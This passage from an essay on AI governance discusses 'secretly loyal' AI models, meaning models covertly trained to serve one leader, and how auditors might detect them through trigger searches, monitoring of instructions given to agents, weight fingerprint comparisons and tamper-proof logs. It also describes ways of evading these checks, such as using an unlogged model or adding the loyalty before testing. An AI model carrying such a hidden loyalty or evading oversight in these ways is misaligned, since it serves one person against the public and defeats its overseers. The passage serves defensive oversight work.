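An auditor who suspects a company's own leaders has an advantage because the list of likely beneficiaries is short. The 2026 essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that the world has about 25 high-priority principals, counting senior officials and the heads of AI companies. Testing 100 possible conditions for each, with 20 Petri conversations per combination, would take 50,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger think such a broad search would be prohibitively expensive. A search limited to five executives of one company would take 10,000 conversations, which a large developer could afford, but it could still miss a condition that nobody thought to include.

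The essay gives several more reasons for optimism. Companies keep training their models, which may erase a loyalty. Models from other companies are unlikely to share it and could check the suspect model's work, if no company is far ahead. Anyone who gets caught also loses the chance to try again. This assumes someone can dismiss the culprit, which is doubtful for a founder with a majority of the votes.

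The essay's best suggestion is to monitor what people ask AI agents to do, because a leader who relies on agents to install a loyalty has to give them that instruction in fairly plain language. The executive in the AI Futures Project's story avoids this monitoring by using a model that keeps no logs. A board should therefore ask for a list of everyone whose conversations with internal models aren't recorded, and at most companies that list ought to be empty.

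Overseers can also compare the weight fingerprints of the model that evaluators tested and the model that the company deployed, which would reveal even a tiny amount of training in between. This comparison would miss a loyalty added before the tests. To find one, an auditor would need tamper-proof logs and a record of where each piece of training data came from, covering executives' jobs as well as everyone else's, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend.
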